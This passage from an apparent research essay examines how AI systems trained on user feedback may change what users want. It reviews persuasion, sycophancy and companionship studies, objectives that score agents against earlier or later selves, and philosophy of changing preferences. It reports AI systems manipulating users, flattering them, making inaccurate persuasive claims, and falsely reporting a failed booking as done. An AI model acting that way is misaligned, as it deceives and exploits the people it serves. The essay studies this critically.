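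Hackenburg and colleagues also rewarded influence on purpose. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's belief. The chatbot then produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one it expected to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, and about 0.6 on average to models that their developers had already trained extensively. The smallest open-source model went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with a much larger commercial one. (Training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations made no significant difference.)

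This is the clearest case in which optimising a system for its effect on people increased that effect in real people. The researchers set that goal deliberately, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary training has the same effect. The change was also in stated attitudes to policies, which usually depend on beliefs about what a policy will do. The most effective of the eight persuasion strategies was to provide a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In Ruth's case, this would be like persuading her that chatting before bed helps her sleep, sometimes with false evidence.

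Sycophantic models can change people's beliefs without being instructed to persuade. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind some numbers. Among the 105 people helped by an ordinary GPT model, confidence in their own hypothesis rose by 5.4 points (0.24 standard deviations). The results varied widely, though, and the figure compares people's confidence with their own earlier confidence, not with that of a control group.

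*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies about disagreements between people raised participants' ratings of how right they had been by 1.08 points and lowered their stated likelihood of repairing the relationship by 0.53. They also raised ratings of reply quality by 0.38 and of the likelihood of using the model again by 0.51. A developer who trained on quality ratings or return visits would therefore reward the same replies that made people less willing to repair the relationship. The study measured a belief and an intention, and both can change while someone values the relationship as much as before.

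Two 2026 experiments tried to measure values more directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings it tried to lower had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 by the time they returned. The ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 of the 47 had ratings in this group. Ratings of other scenarios, which people had discussed with a neutral chatbot, stayed about the same.

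The shifts in ratings could have another explanation, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot always pushed them in that direction. The neutral scenarios are only a partial check on this, since their average was already close to the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule this explanation out. Even so, "moral values" overstates what changed, since people gave new verdicts on the scenarios they had discussed but mostly didn't change their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers.

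*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used a standard psychological questionnaire to measure how much people prioritise 19 values. In the study, 200 US adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. Before advising on one dilemma, three groups could discuss it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. A fourth group read a fixed list of AI-written considerations instead. Compared with that group, the people who had chatted shifted towards personal values, especially achievement and power, and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference was close to zero by the next dilemma, which they handled without AI.

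No one had asked these models to influence anybody, so an ordinary, apparently balanced conversation can change which values people report. The effect disappeared quickly, which suggests that the conversations changed what people had in mind or, in Dietrich and List's terms, that different properties became salient while the weighing relation stayed the same. Daily conversations might have a lasting effect, but Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of only one.

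### A month with a chatbot

The studies closest to Ruth's three months with her app lasted about four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and came back a month later. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activations to make five versions that differed in friendliness, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and claimed to have feelings.

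At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, users of the friendly versions scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. They also reported more sadness at the end of conversations. A single conversation had no significant effect on people's interest in AI companions a month later. Four weeks with a friendly version made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

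For most participants, liking the chatbot and wanting it rose or fell more or less together, but 23% came to want it more while liking it less. Ruth's case was different, because her rating rose as she grew attached. A developer who tracked only ratings would think the 23% were losing interest, while one who tracked return visits might think they were satisfied. It is hard to say which measure better reflects their preferences.

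Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's behaviour themselves, so their trial did not directly test what training rewards. They argue that developers usually train on ratings from single conversations, where friendliness looks best, and they found that chatbots became more friendly in this sense between 2023 and 2025. The effects were strongest at a moderate level of friendliness, not far above that of a typical 2025 model. These findings suggest that training may reward this behaviour, but models could have become friendlier for other reasons, such as companies deciding that customers like it.

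Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured whom people would rather confide in. They worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants said at the start and end whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human. The researchers randomly assigned the topics:

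| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone used ChatGPT, so the comparison is between conversation topics. Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones significantly increased the share of people who would choose AI and reduced the share who would choose a human. Open-ended conversations significantly affected only the share who would choose AI. These are survey answers, and Shi and colleagues don't know whether anyone actually confided less in their friends.

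They also ran two shorter experiments, in which people described an emotional experience for five minutes to either a chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the stranger group had preferred an AI beforehand, so most of the gap arose because talking to a human made people more likely to prefer humans.

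The short experiments also help explain why people might come to prefer a chatbot. After five minutes with one, participants, including those who had asked for a human, rated it as more emotionally supportive than they had expected. They may have learned that it was better at giving support than they thought. If so, a derived preference changed, and the change was for the better if the new belief is true. The results of the month-long trial could reflect the same discovery or a growing taste for company that requires nothing in return, and we can't tell which from the survey answers.

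A related worry is that talking to AI makes human company seem worse by comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers several weeks in which people repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model. The conversations felt good at the time but didn't increase participants' intellectual humility or their connection to the people in their lives, and dealing with other people came to feel like more work. This last effect is closer to a change in what people enjoy than anything in the persuasion experiments, though it could be a contrast that fades once they stop using the model.

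### Which claims the studies support

The table leaves out the three sycophancy papers, which measured beliefs, intentions and feelings about other people.

| Evidence | Did people change? | Did training reward the change? | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues; Kasirzadeh and Evans | Simulated people only | Yes | Simulated tastes |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated people only | Yes, where it raised approval | Simulated feedback and choices |
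| GPT-4o update | Not measured | It rewarded approval | Users' ratings |
| Feed experiments | In some cases, slightly | It rewarded engagement | Political attitudes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes, partly for a month | Yes, deliberately, in some versions | Stated policy attitudes |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes, for two weeks | No, the chatbot had instructions | Verdicts on scenarios |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, until the next task | Not tested | Value priorities |
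| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, by the end of four weeks | No, researchers set the behaviour | Attachment and intentions |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes, by the end of 28 days | Not tested | Stated choice of confidant |

None of these studies establishes all three claims for real people. Based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation, the missing comparison is between a system trained where changing its users can increase its reward and the same system trained where changing them can't. Researchers could approximate this by training one companion chatbot on ratings from people who have used it for a month and another only on ratings from first-time users. They would then randomly assign new users to one of the chatbots and, several months after those users stop using it, ask them what they want.

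Such a trial would deliberately give a chatbot the chance to learn to manipulate real people, and Williams and colleagues cite cost and ethics as reasons for using simulated users. But companies already train on user feedback and compare versions of their models on live users. In its pre-release test of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It could have surveyed the same users again some months later at little extra cost.

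## Should the agent serve the earlier self or the later self?

If OpenAI ran that follow-up survey and found that ChatGPT had changed what many people wanted from it, the company would still have to decide whether its next model should give them what they want now or what they wanted before. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an agent in this situation. The objectives differ in which version of the person scores the agent's actions.

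### Eight objectives

R_θ(t) is the score that a person with preference θ would give step t. The person has preference θ₁ at the first step, θₜ at step t and θ_end after the last step. P_π and P_noop are probabilities under the agent's policy π and under inaction, and EU_θ(π) is the expected total of R_θ(t) over all steps under π.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | In words |
|---|---|---|
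| Real-time reward | Σₜ R_θₜ(t) | Whoever the person is at each step scores that step |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t), separately at each t | The same, but the agent ignores all later steps |
| Final reward | Σₜ R_θ_end(t) | The person at the end scores everything |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R_θ₁(t) | The person at the start scores everything |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P_noop(θₜ = θ) R_θ(t) | The person who would have existed under inaction scores each step |
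| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R_θₜ(t), provided that P_π(ξ^θ) = P_noop(ξ^θ) | Real-time reward, but preferences must evolve as they would under inaction |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R_θp(t), for a chosen θp | One version of the person, picked by the designer, scores everything |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ | No possible version of the person does worse than under inaction |

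Here are the plans they recommend for Bob. He starts out unconverted, but the system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, no mixture of the two actions beats the better plan.

| Objective | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy content three times | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
| Myopic | 10 at each step | −100 at the first step | Leave him alone |
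| Final | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Convert him |
| Initial | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Natural shifts | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Not allowed | Leave him alone |
| Privileged, unconverted Bob chosen | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
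| Privileged, converted Bob chosen | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Convert him |
| ParetoUD | Allowed | Not allowed, since unconverted Bob gets −300 instead of 30 | Leave him alone |

The idea behind real-time reward is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Its defenders could call Bob's case unfair, because if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so terrible, unconverted Bob would have scored it lower. A score of −171 would be enough to protect him, since −171 + 100 + 100 = 29. But converted Bob could then raise each of his scores from 100 to 101, bringing the total to 31. Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting and point out that the two Bobs could keep changing their scores in response to each other forever.

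Myopic reward keeps the same judge but stops the agent from planning ahead, which protects Bob but not the clickbait user.

Final reward relies on hindsight, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. It does worst in Bob's case, where conversion scores higher even over a single step, 100 to 10. It also gives an odd result for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Under final reward, the assistant's best plan is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then let him stop. His old ambition then returns, and he approves in hindsight of a life he hated while living it.

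Initial reward has the agent ignore changes in preferences, in the hope that it will then have no reason to cause them. But it can still cause them as a side effect, as Derek's assistant did. Natural shifts reward is meant to let a person's standards develop as they would have without the AI. Derek's ambition would have lasted without the AI, so the assistant still makes him a poet.

Under constrained real-time reward, the AI may not influence the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could persuade Taylor either way. Undecided Taylor would be equally happy with either career, but after taking one up, Taylor would prefer it to the other. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The constrained objective leads to that outcome, because either career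 would change what Taylor wants.

Privileged reward works well if the designer knows which version of the person to trust, but the designer can't tell this from the scores alone, as Bob and Diana's cases showed. Even a sensible choice can lead to unwanted influence. For example, Derek would still end up a miserable poet if the designer trusted his ambition.

In the table, the system does not show Bob conspiracy content under most of the objectives, but this changes if he starts as a believer. Under the initial and myopic objectives, the system then keeps showing it to him. Under natural shifts reward, it shows the content once and then stops, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120, because Bob would have recovered after one step if the system had done nothing. But if the system makes a new plan before every step, it never stops, because each new plan puts off his recovery until its second step.

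### The case for the earlier self

Unconverted Bob can object that he never agreed to become someone else. Converted Bob's approval doesn't answer this objection, because the system produced that approval by converting him. If that kind of approval counted, a system could justify any change to a person by making it thorough enough that the person approved afterward.

Some philosophers favour the earlier self even when lack of consent isn't the problem. Heathwood discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Faith, who has one set of tests left before she can become an astronaut. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her prefer being a highly regarded Air Force pilot. Dorsey hopes readers will agree that taking the pill would be imprudent, even though Faith would choose to take it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that makes a happy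 person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raises their lifetime well-being. It argues that if the person would rather not take the pill, taking it could be worse for them, however satisfied they would be afterwards.

I would expect a different reaction without the pills, which change people without giving them any reason to change.

If Faith instead spent a year flying and found that she liked it better than astronaut training, few people would call her imprudent for staying a pilot. The cases may show only that people distrust the pill, not that earlier wishes have special authority.

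An agent that always sides with the earlier self also blocks changes that almost everyone would welcome. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, by analogy with the worry that advanced AI could permanently fix a society's values. If Bob starts as a believer and the system optimizes for his initial reward, it keeps him a believer. If he recovers his original outlook, the system converts him again, against his wishes at the time. A therapy chatbot that served a user's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy thought patterns that he endorsed at first, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

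Their most detailed example is a robot that helps a human player in the cooking game *Overcooked*. The player wants a high score but also likes some jobs more than others. Each onion the player puts in a pot adds θ, a number between 0 and 1, to their reward, and each plate of soup they deliver adds 1 − θ. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0. Every dish takes three onions and one plate, so a player who loves onions can get 3 extra points per dish, while a player who loves plates can get only 1.

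A robot can have reason to obstruct the player whether it serves the later self or the earlier one. Suppose the player starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. Under real-time or final reward, which favor the later self, the robot gains by blocking the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions. Under initial reward, which favors the earlier self, it gains by keeping the player away from the onions, even when adding one would raise the score, because the player might acquire a taste for them.

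Updating the agent's picture of the person doesn't reliably fix lock-in. If developers ask Bob again what he wants after a month of conspiracy videos, he will request more of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop across a whole population, in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and learn from the result. It predicts that people will eventually converge on false beliefs. Its evidence is that diversity fell suddenly, and stayed lower, after the release of new GPT versions. That fits the hypothesis but falls well short of showing convergence on false beliefs, and a new model could also reduce diversity by attracting different users or tasks.

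The argument from consent is weaker for a population than for an individual like Bob. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the work of Carroll and colleagues from one user to a society whose values change through cultural drift, generational change or sudden shifts in its environment. When a new generation wants something different, often nobody has changed their mind, so the older generation may dislike the new values but can't object that its own were replaced.

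### The case for the later self

The later self usually knows more. Derek's ambition rests on a guess about what a poet's life is like, and once he has lived it, he knows he hates it. The later self also has to live with the result, as Alice does when her tastes drift and the assistant still serves her a healthy meal.

An agent that serves the later self can exploit its influence over who that self becomes. Final reward, which scores outcomes by the later self's preferences, gives no weight to the person's earlier objections, so every method of producing an equally satisfied person scores the same. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as one way to understand why chatbots trained on people's ratings flatter them, sound more authoritative than they should or hide information.

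One response is to keep the later self's knowledge but remove the agent's influence over it. *RLHS* (2025) tries this with a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements. Someone who rates an answer immediately has to predict how well it will serve them, and the answer can distort that prediction. In the new method, people rate the answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. The simulation uses a model of the world that designers can keep independent of what the chatbot told the person. In the paper's theoretical analysis, hindsight generally reduces misalignment.

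This should help with the chatbot that told a user their trip was booked when the booking had failed. The user might give a thumbs-up right away but wouldn't after a simulated trip to the airport. It wouldn't help with Bob, because hindsight corrects mistaken forecasts and the converted Bob hasn't made one. He would still score his conversion at 100 after seeing everything that followed from it.

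Sometimes a person's answers vary without there being an earlier and a later self to choose between. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 people whose answers they analysed completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 choices in each session. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice involved more tradeoffs.

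Someone who gives two different answers to the same question in one sitting is still essentially the same person. If the difference is noise, the agent should estimate the view behind both answers rather than follow either one. But Keswani and colleagues also found people whose way of deciding changed between sessions. Some of them came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired of answering questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that whether to follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on why the preference changed, which choices alone don't reveal.

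### Which self do current training methods serve?

Developers rarely choose among the eight objectives explicitly, but Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble some of them:

| Training method | Closest objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning | Real-time | A click reflects what the user wants when clicking |
| Recommenders that maximise immediate engagement | Myopic | Only the next click counts |
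| RLHF, counting each word or word fragment as a step | Final | The rater judges the answer after reading all of it |
| RLHF, counting each reply as a step | Myopic | Training rewards only the next reply |
| Learning a reward function once, then optimising it over long conversations | Initial | The function preserves what the person wanted at the start |
| Correcting feedback for cognitive biases | Privileged | The designer decides what an unbiased person would want |

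They introduced constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD themselves, and match no existing method to either.

The match is loose, as the two rows for RLHF show. The same training serves the final self or the momentary one, depending on what the analyst counts as a step. Small changes in how developers collect ratings also matter. If users rated every reply and the chatbot learned to maximise the total over a conversation, its objective would be close to real-time reward. If users gave only one rating, at the end, it would be close to final reward.

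The comparison also depends on three idealised assumptions. The information available to the system must reveal the state of mind of whoever gives the feedback. Preferences must change in the same way in everyone, so what the system learns from one person applies to another. Training must cover the full range of situations and preferences the system will meet later.

Real training meets none of these fully. Paid annotators, rather than a chatbot's later users, often rate its answers, so the direct incentive is to win over the annotators. Treating RLHF as final reward also requires assuming that each annotator starts reading every new answer in the same state of mind and that each word shifts it a little. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. The annotator may only be changing their opinion of one answer, which is very different from Bob's conversion.

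When the assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues treat this mixture as a privileged reward for a person who may not exist. They cite a finding that, under weaker assumptions, RLHF combines raters' preferences as the Borda count does, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking. Nobody chose that rule as a fair way to resolve conflicts between a person's earlier and later preferences. The table is therefore most useful for deciding which kinds of influence developers should test for.

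### Requiring every self to agree

ParetoUD avoids choosing a self by giving all of them a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Inaction always passes, because the two sides are equal when π is π_noop. To rule out inaction when a better policy is available, ParetoUD also requires Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other policy that passes is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

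The rule works well for Taylor. Persuading Taylor to cook or to teach passes, since all three versions prefer either career to being stuck, and inaction is no longer efficient. The rule never adds one version's scores to another's, so the scores don't need to share a scale. Carroll and colleagues present it as a generalisation of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires that people judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

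The rule is overly cautious because it rejects a policy if even one of the person's possible selves prefers inaction. By unconverted Bob's preferences, each showing of conspiracy content scores 110 points lower than inaction, so only inaction passes. For the same reason, Diana's trainer may never nudge her. The rule gets stricter as the number of selves an agent could produce grows, since all of them have to agree.

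Some of the possible selves who object to a policy may never exist. Suppose the system could also show Bob a science documentary, which unconverted Bob scores at 20 and converted Bob at −101. Showing him only documentaries fails the test, because converted Bob scores inaction slightly higher, at −100. But Bob will be converted only if the system shows him conspiracy content. If the designers removed that content from the system's options, Bob could no longer be converted, and showing him only documentaries would pass.

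When both kinds of content are available, the system can make a plan acceptable to converted Bob by including a conspiracy video. Over twelve steps, eleven documentaries and one conspiracy video give unconverted Bob 220 − 100 = 120, the same as inaction. They give converted Bob −1,111 + 100 = −1,011, which is better than the −1,200 he gets from inaction. The plan therefore passes, and inaction is no longer efficient because the plan is better for one Bob and no worse for the other. Following a rule meant to protect Bob, the system would show him a conspiracy video to satisfy a self he has not become.

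The rule can also permit influence that makes someone unhappy. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units of water a day than one, so the rule lets his assistant make him anxious about dehydration, even though this leaves him less satisfied. The rule compares policies by each version's preferences separately, so it doesn't account for the change from a calmer version to a more anxious one.

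Kanwal and Tran object mainly that ParetoUD is too cautious. They expect it to recommend inaction in many real settings and conclude that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality". Inaction always passes the test because it is compared with itself. Kanwal and Tran say it passes because it leaves preferences unchanged, but people also change when an agent does nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

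Kanwal and Tran propose instead that the agent maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to limits on how it may change them. At the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. The agent must keep its influence within a budget and must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences. It should also avoid setting short-term wants against deeper commitments, and keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

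The requirement about the final self doesn't settle Bob's case, because he ends up happy with what happened whether or not he is converted. A budget for influence doesn't distinguish him from Diana, since their preferences change by the same amount. Only the limit on factual errors does, because conspiracy theories would presumably make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a workout needn't mislead Diana about anything.

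Kanwal and Tran say that these constraints are normative choices and not the only correct set. They also acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention works badly when that development already includes addiction or discrimination. They don't specify how large the influence budget should be or how much dissatisfaction to tolerate, so two designers could adopt the framework and still disagree about whether to nudge Diana.

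## Can the interests of successive selves be added together?

The objectives compared so far mostly choose one self to serve or, in the case of ParetoUD, give every possible self a veto. An objective can also give each self some weight and add up the scores. Real-time reward is a simple example, since each Bob scores the step he lives through. Economists and philosophers have long debated such sums, mostly for people making decisions about their own lives.

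Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, describes a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time. At time τ, the person wants to maximise

∫ λ(t − τ) u(C(t), t) dt

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at time t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. The weight on each date changes as time passes, so Monday's best plan may not be the best plan on Tuesday, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

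For example, suppose a pleasure counts in full today and half as much on any later day. On Monday, a treat worth 6 on Tuesday scores 3 and a treat worth 10 on Wednesday scores 5, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday the scores are 6 and 5, so the person takes the smaller treat. Strotz shows that such conflicts are guaranteed to disappear only if the weight shrinks by the same proportion with every unit of time, as in λ(t) = kᵗ. If the weight halves each day, the scores are 3 and 2.5 on Monday and 6 and 5 on Tuesday, and the person prefers the smaller treat on both days.

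Someone who foresees the disagreement can precommit by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Alice did this when she asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The alternative, which Strotz calls consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the later self will actually carry out. If a treat worth 4 were also available on Monday, a consistent planner would take it. Waiting until Wednesday would be better, but Tuesday's self won't wait, and Monday's treat is worth more than Tuesday's, which is worth 3.

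Both strategies let the earlier self manage the later one, but neither settles whose wishes should count. Strotz thinks this question has no easy answer, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and comparing their interests is as hard as comparing those of different people. He suggests letting people bind themselves if the arrangement starts a couple of years later. He reasons that someone is probably as good a judge as anyone between his own interests in 1960 and in 1970, as long as neither self is about to get an immediate reward.

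Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they usually mean the kind of time inconsistency Strotz described. Strotz's person likes the same treats throughout but values them differently depending on how soon they are available. Philosophers have paid more attention to people who come to want something else.

### Whether past desires still count

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit recalls that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base any decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

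Brandt credits Parfit and James Griffin with a counterexample in which a lifelong atheist becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If past desires count for nothing, he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that this shows much about past desires. The man may still hold his atheist values and simply feel tempted to act against them. We would probably react differently to a woman who had been an atheist for just as long but converted in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, had a car accident on the way home and asked for a priest.

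Pettigrew makes a better case for giving weight to past preferences with the example of Blandine, who spent years practising music and studied hard so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. She owes her university place to sacrifices that her past selves made for music. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give that hope some weight, so perhaps Blandine may also give some weight to what her past selves wanted.

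One difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope, while Blandine gave up music. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves kept its values for as long as it existed. But this answer treats her past selves as separate individuals, which someone who shares Brandt's view could refuse to do.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the group, like a chief executive, and should choose the action a with the highest value of

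V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(wₛ)

Each state s specifies what happens in the world, wₛ, and what the person values at every time i. P(s | a) is the probability that the present self assigns to state s if it takes action a. Uₛᵢ(wₛ) is how highly the self at time i in state s values wₛ, and αₛᵢ is that self's weight. The weights in each state add up to 1.

Adding together the interests of successive selves requires combining their values but not their beliefs. A rational person's present beliefs already take account of their past ones, and all beliefs aim at the truth. On Pettigrew's view, values have no such shared aim, so a self whose values were left out would have grounds for complaint.

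His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between two jobs. By her present values, being a police officer scores 3 and being a conservation officer scores 5. If she joins the police she will come to value conformity more, and will then score police work at 10. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values won't change. Leaving out her past selves, the choice depends on how much weight she gives the present one:

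| Weight on present self | Police officer | Conservation officer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |

Pettigrew argues for using a weighted average on the grounds that a group's scores should be no further from its members' scores than they need to be. Suppose three friends score a trip to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and a game of darts at 6, 9 and 3. A group score of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts fails this test, because 6 and 4 would be closer to each friend's scores. Pettigrew proves that any group scores other than a weighted average have this defect, if distance is measured in a straight line.

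The argument doesn't determine the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves them largely open. He suggests giving more weight to selves with a stronger connection to the present one, such as those that made sacrifices for it, share its memories and beliefs, or have similar values. The idea comes from Parfit, who imagines a young Russian socialist who signs a document giving his future estates to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is in an important sense not the person she made the promise to, so he can't release her from it.

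Pettigrew's sum also deals with a puzzle from Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), in which someone knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. Bykvist concludes that how a person would have felt about a life they never lead is irrelevant. In Pettigrew's sum, too, each self scores only the life it is living, so the sum compares how the married self would rate marriage with how the single self would rate being single. It leaves out any regret about the choice.

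Adding the interests of successive selves together can give different answers depending on how finely the person describes the possibilities. In one of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When the description also covers whether the child turns out to be an introvert, and how the parent's values would adjust, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew's solution is to describe everything that any of the selves will ever care about, which would be difficult for someone making a decision.

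### Putting the selves on one scale

Adding Aneri's numbers together makes sense only if her present and future selves' scores are on the same scale. Doubling every score in a utility function, or adding 1 to each, doesn't change the preferences it describes, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

If the same selves will exist whatever the person chooses, only the size of the unit matters. Adding 5 to all of one self's scores raises every option's total by the same amount, provided that self's weight stays the same, so it changes no decision. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police. With a weight of 0.8 on the present, police work scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 and conservation work scores 5. Adding 5 to all of the police self's scores doesn't change what that self wants, but it raises police work to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4 and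 reverses the choice.

One way to compare the preferences of successive selves is to score each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects that a person with a dark imagination could then raise the score of a lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures. He proposes matching differences in scores instead. For example, Aneri might judge that her score for being a police officer with a chocolate ice cream has risen by as much as she used to gain from having chocolate instead of vanilla. Two such matches are enough to put her past and present scores on the same scale.

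Comparing the interests of two successive selves seems feasible for someone looking back, who remembers both sets of values. But Aneri needs the comparison before she joins the police, when she knows only one set.

### What a person can't know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices make this ignorance unavoidable. For many people, the only way to find out what being a parent is like is to become one, and what it is like partly determines how much they will value it. So they can't know the number the calculation needs. Paul suggests that they should instead base the decision on whether they want to discover what parenthood is like. Pettigrew objects that this approach ignores everything else that matters about having a child, and that one might as well decide on moral or aesthetic grounds alone.

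His own answer, which several other philosophers share, is to treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty. In a simplified example, 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Someone who expects to be like them can calculate

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

and compare this with the value of staying childless. Paul replies that people who decide this way are alienated from the decision, because they have let "Big Data" replace their own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this confuses two things. A person who defers to social norms has stopped asking what they value, while a person who consults the statistics is looking for evidence about it.

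Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, objects that the statistics don't amount to knowledge, because a prospective parent also belongs to narrower groups, such as adoptive parents, whose experiences may be different. She thinks a decision with such high stakes requires knowledge. Pettigrew agrees that just copying the percentages would be unjustified, but he thinks more careful estimates can be justified and that requiring knowledge sets the standard too high.

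I find Pettigrew's reply convincing about uncertainty. But the percentages come from other people, and we can't put their scores on one scale by matching differences, because no parent remembers having had another parent's values.

### Choosing which selves will exist

People's values often change to fit their circumstances. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training itself changes recruits' values, so someone who can choose their circumstances can to some extent choose their future values. If all selves have equal weight, adding up their interests then favors choosing values that are easy to satisfy.

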